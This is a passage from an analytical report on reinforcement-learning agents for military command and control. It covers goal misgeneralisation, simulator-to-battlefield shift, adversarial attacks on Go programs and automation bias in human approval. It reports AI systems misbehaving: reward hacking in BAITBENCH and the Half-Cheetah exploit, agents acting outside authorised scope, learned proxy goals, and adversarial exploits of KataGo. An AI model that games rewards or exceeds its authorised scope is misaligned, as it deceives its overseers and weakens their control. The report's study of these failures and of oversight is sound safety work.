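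The reward was correct throughout, but training changes a network's weights only in response to the rewards the agent actually receives. In every training level, "reach the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same reward, so which one the network learned depended on which was easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the agent does nothing sensible. A company that manoeuvres well towards the wrong place can do far more damage than one that stalls in unfamiliar terrain.

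Another of their tests had no defined "right" behaviour. The researchers trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then had it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. Its designers may have meant it to seek the shape rather than the colour, but either goal would have earned the same reward in training.

The TigerClaw scenario has the same structure. Objective Lion always lay east of the wadi, so "seize the objective" and "get across and head east" required much the same movements. This is an inference from the published set-up. Nobody has reported that the agents learned the wrong goal, but tests on the same map would probably not have revealed it.

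*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows how many training situations must separate the two goals for training to rule out the wrong one. Let α be the proportion that do, with returns scaled from 0 to 1. A policy that pursues the wrong goal can lose at most α on average in training, because it does perfectly well in all other situations. If training stops within ε of the best possible average return, it can therefore accept such a policy when α is no greater than ε. For example, if 0.5 per cent of training battles separate the goals and training gets within 1 per cent of the optimum, the average return cannot reveal the wrong goal. In use, if a proportion β of situations separates the goals and the policy loses more than C in each, its average loss can exceed βC. If β is 0.9 and C is 0.8, that is a loss of more than 0.72.

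The researchers then trained a simulated mouse in three kinds of maze. In two of them, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until the right and wrong goals led to different behaviour in about 10 per cent of the levels. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. Langosco and colleagues had found that 2 per cent greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun, so no single percentage is safe for every task.

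Abdel Sadek and colleagues had better results with training that seeks out the revealing cases. For each level θ it estimates the policy's regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best that any policy could do there:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

The program then trains more often on levels with high regret, such as those where the mouse runs to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. In the maze where the cheese usually sat in a corner, every regret-based method tested produced the right goal even when only 1 per cent of levels were separating levels. The most advanced method succeeded at every proportion tested above zero, but it used the exact best return for each level, which no military simulator could supply. With estimated returns, it did worse than ordinary training in the most complex maze. The approach also requires that developers can generate the separating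 situations and that the reward is still correct in them.

Retraining an agent for a new task may not remove an old goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach an object of one shape and colour, then trained copies of them to reach a different one. They then tested which of two objects the agents reached first in a maze, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that the second stage never rewarded. When the two goals shared a feature, swapping the order of training could change the final preferences considerably. Similarly, an agent trained first to escort truck convoys and later to attack might still stay near the trucks.

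The preferences also followed a pattern, which is somewhat encouraging. Brown and Young built a model with 57 adjustable numbers that predicted the choices of 298 agents from their training histories. It worked even for agents trained in two stages when it had been fitted only to agents trained in one. But they used one type of network, one training algorithm and very simple mazes. A version of the model that ignored the order of training did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences.

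### From the simulator to the battlefield

An agent learning Go or StarCraft II trains on the game itself, so the rules stay the same after training. A military simulator is a model of war, and anything the model gets wrong becomes a difference between training and use. Researchers call this distribution shift.

Deployment can differ from training in any part of the decision process. The starting positions may be unlike any in training. The observations may be wrong or late, as when radios fail. The same action may also have different consequences, which means the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) have changed.

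In an invented example of the effect of a change in consequences, an agent can send a company through a ford or round by a bridge. Getting through the ford gives a reward of 10 and getting stuck gives −10. The bridge is safe but slow and gives 5. In the simulator, the company gets through the ford 90 per cent of the time.

- Ford in the simulator: (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 10) = 8
- Ford after heavy rain, with a 60 per cent chance: (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2
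- Bridge in either case: 5

The bridge becomes the better choice once the ford's chance of success drops below 75 per cent. If rainfall is not an input to the agent, the policy keeps choosing the ford. The critic also learned from the simulator, so it still predicts a return of 8, and staff who treated this estimate as a sign of confidence would see no warning.

*Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control* (Walsh, Menthe and colleagues, 2021), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examines which features of command make it hard for software. It identifies ten characteristics of command-and-control problems and eight capabilities that a solution might need, and uses a panel of experts to decide which capabilities each characteristic calls for. Drawing on RAND's work, the TigerClaw researchers noted that command differs from games with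 fixed rules. Success at such games is therefore a poor guide to success in command, since they test almost none of the changes that weather, failing equipment and bad intelligence bring. Walsh and colleagues recommend choosing measures of performance, effectiveness and suitability for a particular command-and-control process and assessing AI systems against those.

No armed force appears to have published a trial of moving an agent trained for C2 from simulation to real units, so it is not publicly known how much worse the agent would perform. Developers can vary the simulated weather, terrain and equipment so that training covers more conditions. This helps with differences they can imagine and simulate, but not with a mistake present in every simulated run, such as a wrong assumption about how soldiers behave under fire.

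Agents can also lose options they had throughout training, such as when ammunition runs out or a bridge is gone. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested this in small games, including card games, by blocking some of an agent's moves. In variants of the poker game Leduc, an attacker who chose which moves to block had 2.2 times the effect of random blocking in a game with 50 states and 4.8 times in one with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training. War has vastly more possible states than either game, so the exact ratios have little bearing on it, but the trend suggests that tests with random breakdowns will understate what an intelligent enemy can do.

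### Opponents who search for weaknesses

The strongest evidence on this point comes from Go, where computer programs have long beaten the best human players. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available program. They kept KataGo unchanged and trained an adversary solely to beat it. The adversary used less than 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, and won more than 97 per cent of their games when KataGo was playing at superhuman strength.

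The adversary played Go badly enough to lose to amateurs, but it beat KataGo by luring it into building a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo then left open to capture. Looking further ahead helped KataGo only partly, as the adversary still won 72 per cent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions for each move. The same tactic worked on other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it unaided.

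KataGo's developers began training it on positions from the attack. Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024).

| Defence | Result against the old attack | Result against a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on examples of the attack | Never lost | Lost 92% of games; the adversary needed 8% of the defence's computing power |
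| Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence | Largely held | Lost 81% of games; the adversary needed under 5% of the defended program's computing power |
| A different type of neural network | Lost to ring-shaped attacks | Not a separate test |

The defences helped the programs resist attacks they had seen, and the program that went through nine rounds was harder to beat when it searched further ahead. But most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring, a pattern that a novice can learn to avoid after a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the cause is self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself and so rarely meets an opponent that plays differently. No later study appears to report a Go program that withstands newly trained adversaries.

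A win rate against a fixed opponent therefore tells a commander little about a thinking one. An agent that always plays paper in rock-paper-scissors has a perfect record against an opponent programmed to play rock, and loses every game to anyone who notices. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same criticism of tests against fixed opponents and measures exploitability instead, which is the average amount that a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply. In a game of n players:

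e(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ [max uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(π)]

Here uᵢ is player i's expected payoff, πᵢ′ is any strategy player i might switch to, and π₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. The result is zero only when no player can gain by switching.

Computers can calculate exactly how exploitable a policy is in small games, but not in Go, let alone in a battle. The practical substitute is to train an attacker against the policy and see how well it does. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several training methods for two-player games this way. Agents that had trained against varied opponents were generally harder to exploit than one that had trained alone, but the attacker eventually won more than half its games against all of them. Another method, from *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches directly for game situations in which a policy fails, without training an attacker.

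TigerClaw's Red force did not adapt to the agent, so the results do not measure how exploitable the agent is. Exploiting it would be harder in one respect than exploiting KataGo, because the Go researchers could feed positions to KataGo's network as often as they liked. A Red commander would have to capture a copy of the agent, build an imitation or learn from watching it fight. The enemy would have few chances to watch a policy that was trained for one mission and then discarded. But if all such policies are trained in the same simulator with the same reward, they may share a weakness, as the Go programs did.

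### Training runs and teammates

Two training runs with the same reward, simulator and settings can produce different policies, because the network starts from random weights and its early random actions determine what it experiences next. Skalse and colleagues observe that deep RL often gives highly variable results that fall short of the best possible. Corbett's five training variants showed that changing the settings can have as large an effect.

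Chance differences between training runs do not explain all unexpected behaviour. The agents that ignored the coin in CoinRun did so across several runs, and two long OpSim runs ended with similar Blue losses. Measuring how much runs vary takes time and has to be done for each task, but a company leader with six hours to plan has time for only one training run, or perhaps two. Nobody has published a figure for how often training a C2 agent produces a seriously flawed policy. If it happened in 5 per cent of runs, independently of each other, then over 20 missions with one run for each, the chance of receiving at least one flawed policy would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent.

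Several agents can also produce a bad result even when each one does what it learned. Suppose two agents trained separately and each commands one company. For either company alone, a northern crossing is worth 10 and a southern one 7. If both companies arrive at the northern crossing together, they block each other under fire and each gets 3.

| | Second company north | Second company south |
|---|---|---|
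| First company north | 3 + 3 = 6 | 10 + 7 = 17 |
| First company south | 7 + 10 = 17 | both south: not tested |

Each agent has learned to go north, so together they collect 6 out of a possible 17. Testing them one at a time would not reveal this problem. Training them together could reveal it, but each agent then learns habits that suit its partner, and replacing one with a newer version changes the conditions for the other.

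An agent can also go wrong by learning to follow a teammate. *Institutional AI* (2026) recounts an experiment by Shah and others in which an agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the bot despite being penalised. An agent that trained beside a competent lead platoon might likewise follow one that is lost.

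### What an operator can predict

When asked whether an agent is predictable, an engineer may think about its average results, an operator may think about its next order, and an investigating officer may think about its reasons. An agent can be predictable in any one of these respects but not in the others.

An agent's average performance is the easiest part of its behaviour to predict. If it wins 90 of 100 simulated battles, its true win rate in that simulator is probably between about 84 and 96 per cent. This estimate applies only to battles drawn from the same conditions. The Go program KataGo had an excellent record against strong players, and that record contained no sign that it would lose to a program amateurs could beat.

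Engineers can calculate the probability of each action a frozen policy might take by running the network on a known observation. An operator cannot do this mentally, and nobody knows the observation ten steps ahead, because it depends on the enemy. Watching earlier rollouts helps predict actions while conditions stay similar. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) explains formally why this can fail when conditions change. Two goals can lead to identical behaviour everywhere in training and different behaviour elsewhere, so no quantity of training observations can distinguish them. The maze results are more encouraging. Brown and Young gave each object a score, and the scores correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90 per cent of the pairs held back for testing. However, the scores predict only a tendency over 100 attempts, not the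 agent's next turn in the maze.

Knowing why the agent chose an action matters most when conditions are about to change. An officer who has watched a hundred rollouts may correctly expect the tanks to turn north without knowing whether the agent chose that route to avoid Red's radar or because the ground is better. Both explanations fit the agent's behaviour until the radar moves. Identifying the right explanation is difficult even for researchers with full access to the agent. Langosco and colleagues had to run extra experiments to decide whether the CoinRun agent was heading right or towards the wall at the end of the level. They also found that the actor and the critic had learned different proxies, so an explanation based on the critic's estimates might not describe what drives the agent's actions.

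One way around this is to train a policy that people can read. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes SYMPOL, a method that learns a decision tree instead of a neural network. In a small grid world with a goal and patches of lava, inspecting the tree revealed that the agent had not learned the actual task, and the agent got stuck when the goal or the lava moved. A new tree trained on varied layouts solved them and was still readable. A tree that directed 13 units from 481 inputs would be far larger, and there is no evidence yet that a staff officer could read it in time.

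### The case for surprise

Some developers of these agents would object that an agent that never surprises its operator has little value, because planners can already draw up the plans they expect. TigerClaw's northern route was useful because the staff had not thought of it. The German researchers found that a very detailed reward rules out such discoveries.

The objection is a good one, and mission command, which leaves the method to subordinates, partly supports it. A surprising method that serves the commander's purpose is welcome, but the commander has reason to fear an agent that pursues a different purpose or relies on conditions that will not hold outside the simulator.

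The reward cannot distinguish a discovery from an exploit. Skalse and colleagues cite an agent that learned to cartwheel in a running simulation called Half-Cheetah and beat earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator. Judged by score alone, this was a great success. Operators need other evidence to tell a discovery from an exploit, such as the judgement of an officer who knows the ground or results from a second simulator with different faults.

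An unexpected move can be dangerous even if it is otherwise good, because artillery, aircraft and neighbouring units act on where they expect friendly forces to be. A company that turns without warning may come under fire from its own side, and a reward that covers only that company will not include this risk.

### How special is reinforcement learning?

Most of these problems also affect systems that never use RL. The targeting software now in service mainly classifies images and signals, a task that programs usually learn from examples people have labelled (supervised learning). Such a program can rely on a feature that merely accompanied the right answer in its examples, which Langosco and colleagues compare with goal misgeneralisation. If every enemy tank in the training pictures stands on sand, the program may partly learn to detect sand. New camouflage or a different sensor is a distribution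 shift, and small deliberate changes to an image can fool even very accurate classifiers. But people supply each training example and its answer, so a classifier has little opportunity to find and exploit a bug in a physics simulator.

Language-model agents share more with RL agents, partly because RL is now one stage of their training. *BAITBENCH* (2026) gave them machine-learning tasks with optional shortcuts that would raise their score without solving the real problem. Across all models and tasks, judges classed the final submission as reward hacking in 57.1 per cent of their decisions. An explicit instruction to produce valid work lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points, and the rate for DeepSeek V4 Pro rose by 8.3 points. The tasks were designed to tempt the agents, so the rate would probably be lower in ordinary work. *Institutional AI* also cites a test in which the language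 model Gopher asked needless questions about sums whose values it already had, apparently because its examples had always included a question. In August 2026, OpenAI reported that agents it was evaluating had acted outside their authorised scope in July.

Language models add variation that a simple RL agent lacks. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024) point out in *Human control of AI systems* that operators steer such systems through prompts, which can take endless forms, and that providers regularly update the underlying models. A staff could freeze a small simulator-trained policy and know exactly which version it was using. On the other hand, language models are trained on a great deal of text about bridges, hospitals and the laws of war. This gives them knowledge that an agent trained only in OpSim lacks, though they may apply it badly.

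Human subordinates have versions of all these problems. People exploit badly chosen targets. Skalse and colleagues mention, for example, universities that turned away their best-qualified applicants to look more selective in the rankings. Soldiers who trained in one climate make mistakes in another, deception works on experienced generals, and two lieutenants will carry out the same order differently. So it would be unfair to expect an agent to be perfectly predictable when no officer is.

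Human officers still have several advantages over trained systems. A subordinate ordered to take a ridge understands, without being told, that the commander wants the bridge left intact, and can ask if the order is unclear. Amateur Go players easily learned to counter the ring attack, while the programs kept losing to new versions of it after many thousands of practice games. Human errors also vary from person to person, whereas all copies of a policy share the same blind spot, so an enemy who finds it in one can use it against the rest.

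RL is distinctive because it combines trial and error with long chains of action. The agent learns from experience it generates itself, and training reinforces whatever raises its score, whether that is sound tactics or a fault in the simulator. Its actions also change the situations it meets later, so an early mistake can lead to conditions that training never covered. For example, an agent that sends its reserve through the wrong crossing has to fight the rest of the battle from that position, whereas a supervised program that misclassifies one image may still classify the next one correctly.

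## Why an operator's approval may not amount to control

Trained agents can behave in ways their operators do not expect, so one safeguard is to have a person approve each recommendation before anyone acts on it. This works only if the person can recognise a bad recommendation and is in a position to refuse it. The best-known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. People may not look at readily available contrary evidence or, in the stronger form of the bias, may see it and follow the machine anyway. Even an alert and sceptical officer can approve a bad plan, because much of the decision has already been made by the time a recommendation appears.

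### From the screen to the decision

Suppose an agent trained in a simulator recommends that a battalion cross a river at a northern ford, and an operations officer has to accept or reject the plan.

Before an officer is asked to approve a plan, the agent has discarded nearly all the alternatives. The officer sees the plan with the highest expected return, but not the one that scored slightly lower and would have left a bridge standing. Some designs add another round of selection. Intelligent Ship, a project run by Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), had software agents work with human operators in a simulated naval command system. In *Human Autonomy Teaming in Naval C2*, Tate and Cooke describe one of these agents, CIAO, which used RL to arbitrate between conflicting courses of action proposed by other agents. They envisage such arbitrators at several levels. One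 might choose between two navigation agents, and another might then rank the results against constraints such as the power available, so an officer would see only the options that passed both rounds.

At a 2023 panel summarised in *Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023), Gregor Pavlin of the defence company Thales said that when software only detects objects in satellite images, people further along the chain can still catch its errors. He said there is much less of a human buffer when software selects actions. Jurriaan van Diggelen of the Dutch research organisation TNO suggested setting out the pros and cons of several actions. This gives users more to be critical about than a single top choice, but the software would still decide which actions to list.

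The officer checks the ford plan against the map. If the map software uses the same sensor reports as the agent, the map and the plan will agree even when a report is wrong. An independent check needs a different source, such as a scout at the ford. Neil Davison of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the panel that such cross-checking is one practical way to retain human judgement. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law, doubted that anyone using such systems judges independently, because the machine's influence on a decision becomes impossible to separate from the person's.

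The officer also cannot see why the agent prefers the ford, and so has no particular reason to ask about rain upstream.

An operator may also have no time to ask questions. Klonowska pointed out that what a person can do with a decision aid depends on whether they have one, three or five hours to decide. Deadlines in targeting have become much shorter than that. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite a report that U.S. Central Command used the Maven Smart System in the war against Iran to get information to senior commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. But they think early reports that operators of Israel's Lavender system had only seconds for each decision are probably wrong, and point instead to the confidence levels that commanders had accepted. If they are right, the most important choice was the confidence threshold, which was set before any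 operator saw a name.

An officer who rejects the ford then has to come up with another plan. Corbett's squad planner takes hours to train an agent for each mission, so a leader using it would probably have no time to train a second one.

In air defence the price can be far higher. In an invented example, a screen warns that an approaching aircraft is a missile. If the operator holds fire and the warning is right, 50 people die. If the operator fires and the aircraft is a friendly jet, its crew of two die. With p as the probability that the warning is right, firing has the lower expected loss when:

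50p > 2(1 − p), or p > 2/52, about 4 per cent

An operator who is 90 per cent sure that a warning is false could still have good reason to fire. The record would show that a person approved the engagement, but not whether that person believed the warning.

### An hour of recommendations

Workload alone can prevent an operator from properly checking what they approve. Suppose a system produces 40 recommendations an hour and each takes two minutes to check properly. Checking all 40 would take 80 minutes, so a single operator would have to skip or rush at least 10 of them every hour.

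Suppose also that 5 per cent of the recommendations are wrong, or two an hour, and that a proper check catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. If the operator checks 30 at random and approves the rest, the expected number of wrong recommendations that get through each hour is:

(2 × 30/40 × 0.2) + (2 × 10/40) = 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8

Over ten hours that makes eight, and nobody will have checked five of them. The calculation assumes that the operator never tires and has no other duties.

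A second operator raises the checking capacity to 120 minutes an hour, which is enough for all 40 recommendations if they are spread evenly over the hour. But if 20 of them arrive within ten minutes, they need 40 minutes of checking, and the two operators have only 20 minutes between them in that period. A headquarters could concentrate on the recommendations that would do the most harm if wrong, provided it has a way to identify them that does not rely on the agent's own estimates.

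Armies tend to adopt such systems partly to save staff, which makes the problem worse. Kahn and colleagues write that about 20 people in the U.S. 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq War. If both groups handled the same number of targets, each person using Maven had about a hundred times as many to look at.

### How often people follow wrong advice

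In the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, Horowitz and Kahn (2023, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*) asked 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries to decide whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile. Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and a time limit of seven or ten seconds. In most of these ten rounds, an AI or a human analyst recommended an answer after the participant had given one, and the participant could switch. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

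People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to follow its advice. Their estimated chance of switching after advice from the AI was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. People who were less skilled at the task also switched more often. Those who had got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect practice score.

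Switching was sometimes correct, so these figures measure influence rather than error. A well-tested human analyst persuaded participants most often, but among sources still in testing, they were more willing to follow the AI.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The results for AI advice come from the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide.

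| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch to correct AI advice, as a share of all counted trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well the source had been tested. They switched in 8.5 per cent of cases when it had been extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it had not, while the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases.

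The last row of the table probably overstates how often cadets distrusted good advice. Kahn and colleagues read it as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow good advice from a machine. They describe selecting trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, 44 per cent of them with AI advice, would produce about 519 trials before any selection, and the published count is 516. The count seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet, and a cadet who was already right had no reason to switch.

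The difference in following wrong advice seems more reliable, and it remained after adjustment for practice scores and background in AI. Military training may explain it, as Kahn and colleagues suggest, but they acknowledge they cannot prove this. The difference could also arise because the public took the survey in 2022, before ChatGPT and similar tools were in wide use, or because West Point selects its students.

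The participants' task was also easier than supervising a planning agent, at least in the rounds that produced these results. They had the aircraft in front of them and a guide to check it against, and they could refuse advice without penalty. The advice was often wrong, which may have kept them alert. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator whose agent is right 99 times in 100 gets very little practice at catching mistakes.

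No public experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure how serving operators respond to wrong recommendations from an RL agent. The Dstl project came closer by having military advisers act as the operators in its naval scenario, but the researchers assessed trust, usability and awareness of the situation only qualitatively. The trials revealed difficulties in managing the system and its information, and Tate and Cooke suggest adding a software "manager", partly to help people keep track of what the agents are doing.

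### Explanations and mental models

An operator's mental model is a working idea of what the agent will do and why, and explanations are supposed to improve it. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) distinguishes local explanations, which cover one decision, from global ones, which cover the whole policy, and proposes a tool that explains agents through demonstrations of their behaviour. For the officer at the river, a local explanation would cover the agent's choice of the ford, and a global one would cover how it chooses crossings in general.

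*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested two kinds of explanation on 124 people who were not AI experts. The participants watched an RL agent play a simple strategy game. One explanation was a saliency map that highlighted what the agent was attending to, and the other was a set of bars that split its predicted reward into types. Participants saw the map, the bars, both or neither, and only those who saw both had significantly better mental models of the agent than those who saw neither. Each group averaged only about 31 people, so the experiment could have missed a small benefit from the map or the bars alone. Similar bars would suit an agent like TigerClaw's, because they could show an officer how much of a plan's expected reward came from enemy losses and how much from ground gained.

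People also have to learn how to read an explanation. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), participants judged whether saliency maps matched clips of an agent playing Pacman. Their accuracy rose from 56.5 per cent in the first half of the trials to 65.5 per cent in the second. Guessing would give about 50 per cent, so participants were still far from reliable after practice.

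Two studies from 2025 had better results. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), participants watched part of an agent's run, predicted its next action, read an explanation written by a language model, and predicted again. The odds of a correct prediction were 4 to 18 times higher with the new explanations than with the alternatives, which included no explanation. Results did not differ significantly from those with explanations by human experts. Participants also had to mark any false statements, a sensible precaution because a language model can write a convincing but false explanation.

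*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) studies a setting closer to command, in which four agents share four search-and-rescue tasks. For some questions, participants saw a map on which a task had failed and the conditions the agents had not met, then predicted what would happen on a second map. They answered more questions correctly than with an older method, which described each agent separately and left out how the agents depended on one another. An officer supervising several companies needs to know about such dependencies, since one company may be waiting for another to do something.

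Neither study tested people under fire or with an enemy trying to deceive them. Predicting the next action is also easier than spotting a misgeneralised goal.

Explanations can also do harm by making people more confident but no better at predicting the agent. The evidence for this comes mainly from research on decision aids in general. Kahn and colleagues, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Higher trust is an improvement only if the agent deserves it. Experiments on RL agents can show when explanations raise trust without improving understanding, if they measure the two separately. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) does this, with one hypothesis that explanations would help people recognise why an agent failed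 and another that they would raise trust.

### Reviewing an agent after the battle

Operators can also improve their mental models when they aren't under time pressure. The U.S. Army's after-action review gives a unit feedback after a collective exercise. The U.S. Army Research Institute explains that the confusion and stress of an exercise hide how individuals' actions affected the mission's outcome. It is similarly difficult to see how individual orders affected the outcome of a rollout that contains thousands of small ones.

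Researchers at Oregon State University adapted after-action review for judging RL agents and called their version AAR/AI. *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)* (2021) says that without a set process, two people may judge the same agent differently simply because they used different methods. In AAR/AI, the reviewer follows a series of steps to assess the agent and record what they have understood. The first study, *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020), found both strengths and weaknesses in the process and its explanations. *Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues) added visual tools so that people who know the subject but not AI could work out why an agent failed in a more complex environment.

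The early studies were qualitative, so they do not establish that officers who had used AAR/AI would approve fewer bad plans. Still, the group's aim of helping reviewers decide when they would want the agent to act on their behalf suits military use. An officer can work on that question for days before an operation, but not on a recommendation that needs an answer in two minutes. The method requires an agent that stays the same long enough for someone to review it, and an agent trained the same afternoon for a single mission leaves little time for review.

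### Accidents in air defence

Air-defence crews have worked with automated recommendations for decades, and their accidents are the closest historical parallel. The systems involved applied rules that engineers had written, and none was an RL agent.

In 2003, two accidents involving the U.S. Patriot system, including the shooting down of a British Tornado, killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures. The automated tracking and the equipment for telling friend from foe went wrong, and established practice was to default to the automated settings. Blaming the deaths on individual carelessness would therefore be misleading, since operators who accepted the system's output were doing what their organisation normally did. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if procedures for current systems require people to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy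 warrants, the fault lies higher up in the organisation.

Wrongly rejecting a system's output can be as deadly as wrongly accepting it. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Training crews simply to distrust automation might have helped in 2003, but it would not have prevented this shootdown.

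In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied air-defence incidents alongside accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot and Boeing and Airbus aircraft. They conclude that automation bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors, and that better training, design and procedures can reduce it.

### The congressional hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission of the U.S. House of Representatives held a hearing on military AI. The official notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), refers to growing concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". Oliverio (2026) reports in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses told Congress human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of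 decisions made with AI.

The five listed witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston. The list included no serving operators, defence officials or suppliers, so the hearing presented outside experts' concerns without a response from the people who run these systems. It covered decision-support and targeting tools in general and provided no direct evidence about agents trained in simulators.

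In March, more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the bombing of a girls' school in Minab, Iran, which killed at least 175 people, most of them children. According to Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), they asked whether the military had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, and whether a person had verified it. The New York Times had reported a preliminary finding that U.S. forces hit the school by mistake while attacking an adjacent base that had once included the building. Whether AI played any role has not been publicly established. But if the target came from an outdated record, a person who checked it against the same record would have found nothing wrong.

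### What people add

People make serious mistakes when they work unaided. In practice rounds with no time limit, the members of the public whom Kahn and colleagues matched with the cadets identified 52 per cent of aircraft correctly, barely better than chance. Most of them would have done better by blindly following a program that was right 90 per cent of the time.

A person and a machine can outperform either one alone if they make different mistakes. In a task with two possible answers, let p be the probability that the machine is right, a the share of its correct recommendations that the operator accepts, and c the share of its wrong ones that the operator rejects. The accuracy of the pair is:

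pa + (1 − p)c

Suppose the machine's recommendations are correct 90 per cent of the time and the operator catches half of its errors. If the operator accepts 98 per cent of the correct recommendations, the pair is right 93.2 per cent of the time, which is better than the machine alone. If the operator catches just as many errors but accepts only 90 per cent of the correct recommendations, the pair is right 86 per cent of the time, which is worse than the machine alone.

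The aircraft experiments cannot show how often real teams achieve such a gain, because the researchers decided at random whether the advice was correct. No public trial appears to have compared an officer working with an RL planner to either one working alone.

The operator also contributes more than accuracy. Van Diggelen gave the example of a commander who must choose between protecting the troops and completing the mission. Software can estimate the risk to each, he argued, but a person should decide how to weigh them. An RL agent's reward function has already set that weighting, so approving the agent's plan is not the same as deciding how to weigh the risks.

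In *Trust in AI*, a paper for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, Balis and O’Neill (2022) argue that insisting on meaningful human control is no longer an adequate response to military AI. They think more oversight of the technology will not prevent misuse, and that armed forces should instead change their training, careers and headquarters so that commanders can both work with artificial teammates and challenge them. This is a persuasive argument against simply requiring more approvals, which in the capacity example would only lengthen the queue. Their proposal is less persuasive as an alternative to control, because even a well-trained commander needs time and independent information to challenge an artificial teammate.

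### Telling supervision from a signature

Davison warned the 2023 panel against turning the person into a "rubber stamp". The failures described above suggest what to look for, and an inspector could check most of it without examining the agent's neural network.

| What the operator needs | How to check |
|---|---|
| Real alternatives | Compare the options on the screen with those the software discarded |
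| Evidence that the agent did not use | Trace what the operator consults back to its original source |
| Knowledge of what the plan depends on | Ask which change would make the plan fail, then try that change in the simulator |
| Enough time | Record how long each check takes during the busiest hour |
| Freedom to refuse | Find out what happened after earlier refusals, and whether a fallback plan existed |
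| Skill without the system | Have the operator do the task unaided |

Some of these checks can take place before a system enters service. Dstl's researchers searched an air-defence scenario for "hot-spots", moments when a decision's complexity or the speed required puts the command team under pressure. A headquarters could add staff at those moments or, where that would be too slow, grant authority in advance. Tate and Cooke also suggest that operators may need to take manual control in peacetime to keep up their experience and learn the automation's limits.

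The rate at which operators refuse recommendations is a poor measure of control by itself. An operator who approves 99 per cent of them may be careless, or the agent may be very good. Testers can distinguish the two cases by planting recommendations they know to be wrong, but they need a fair number of them. If an operator catches all 30 planted errors, the true miss rate could still be nearly 10 per cent, because someone who misses 9.5 per cent of errors has about a 5 per cent chance of catching 30 in a row (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). Planting false recommendations in a real operation would be dangerous, so these tests belong in exercises, where operators may well be more alert than they would be ten nights into a campaign.

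## What meaningful human control requires

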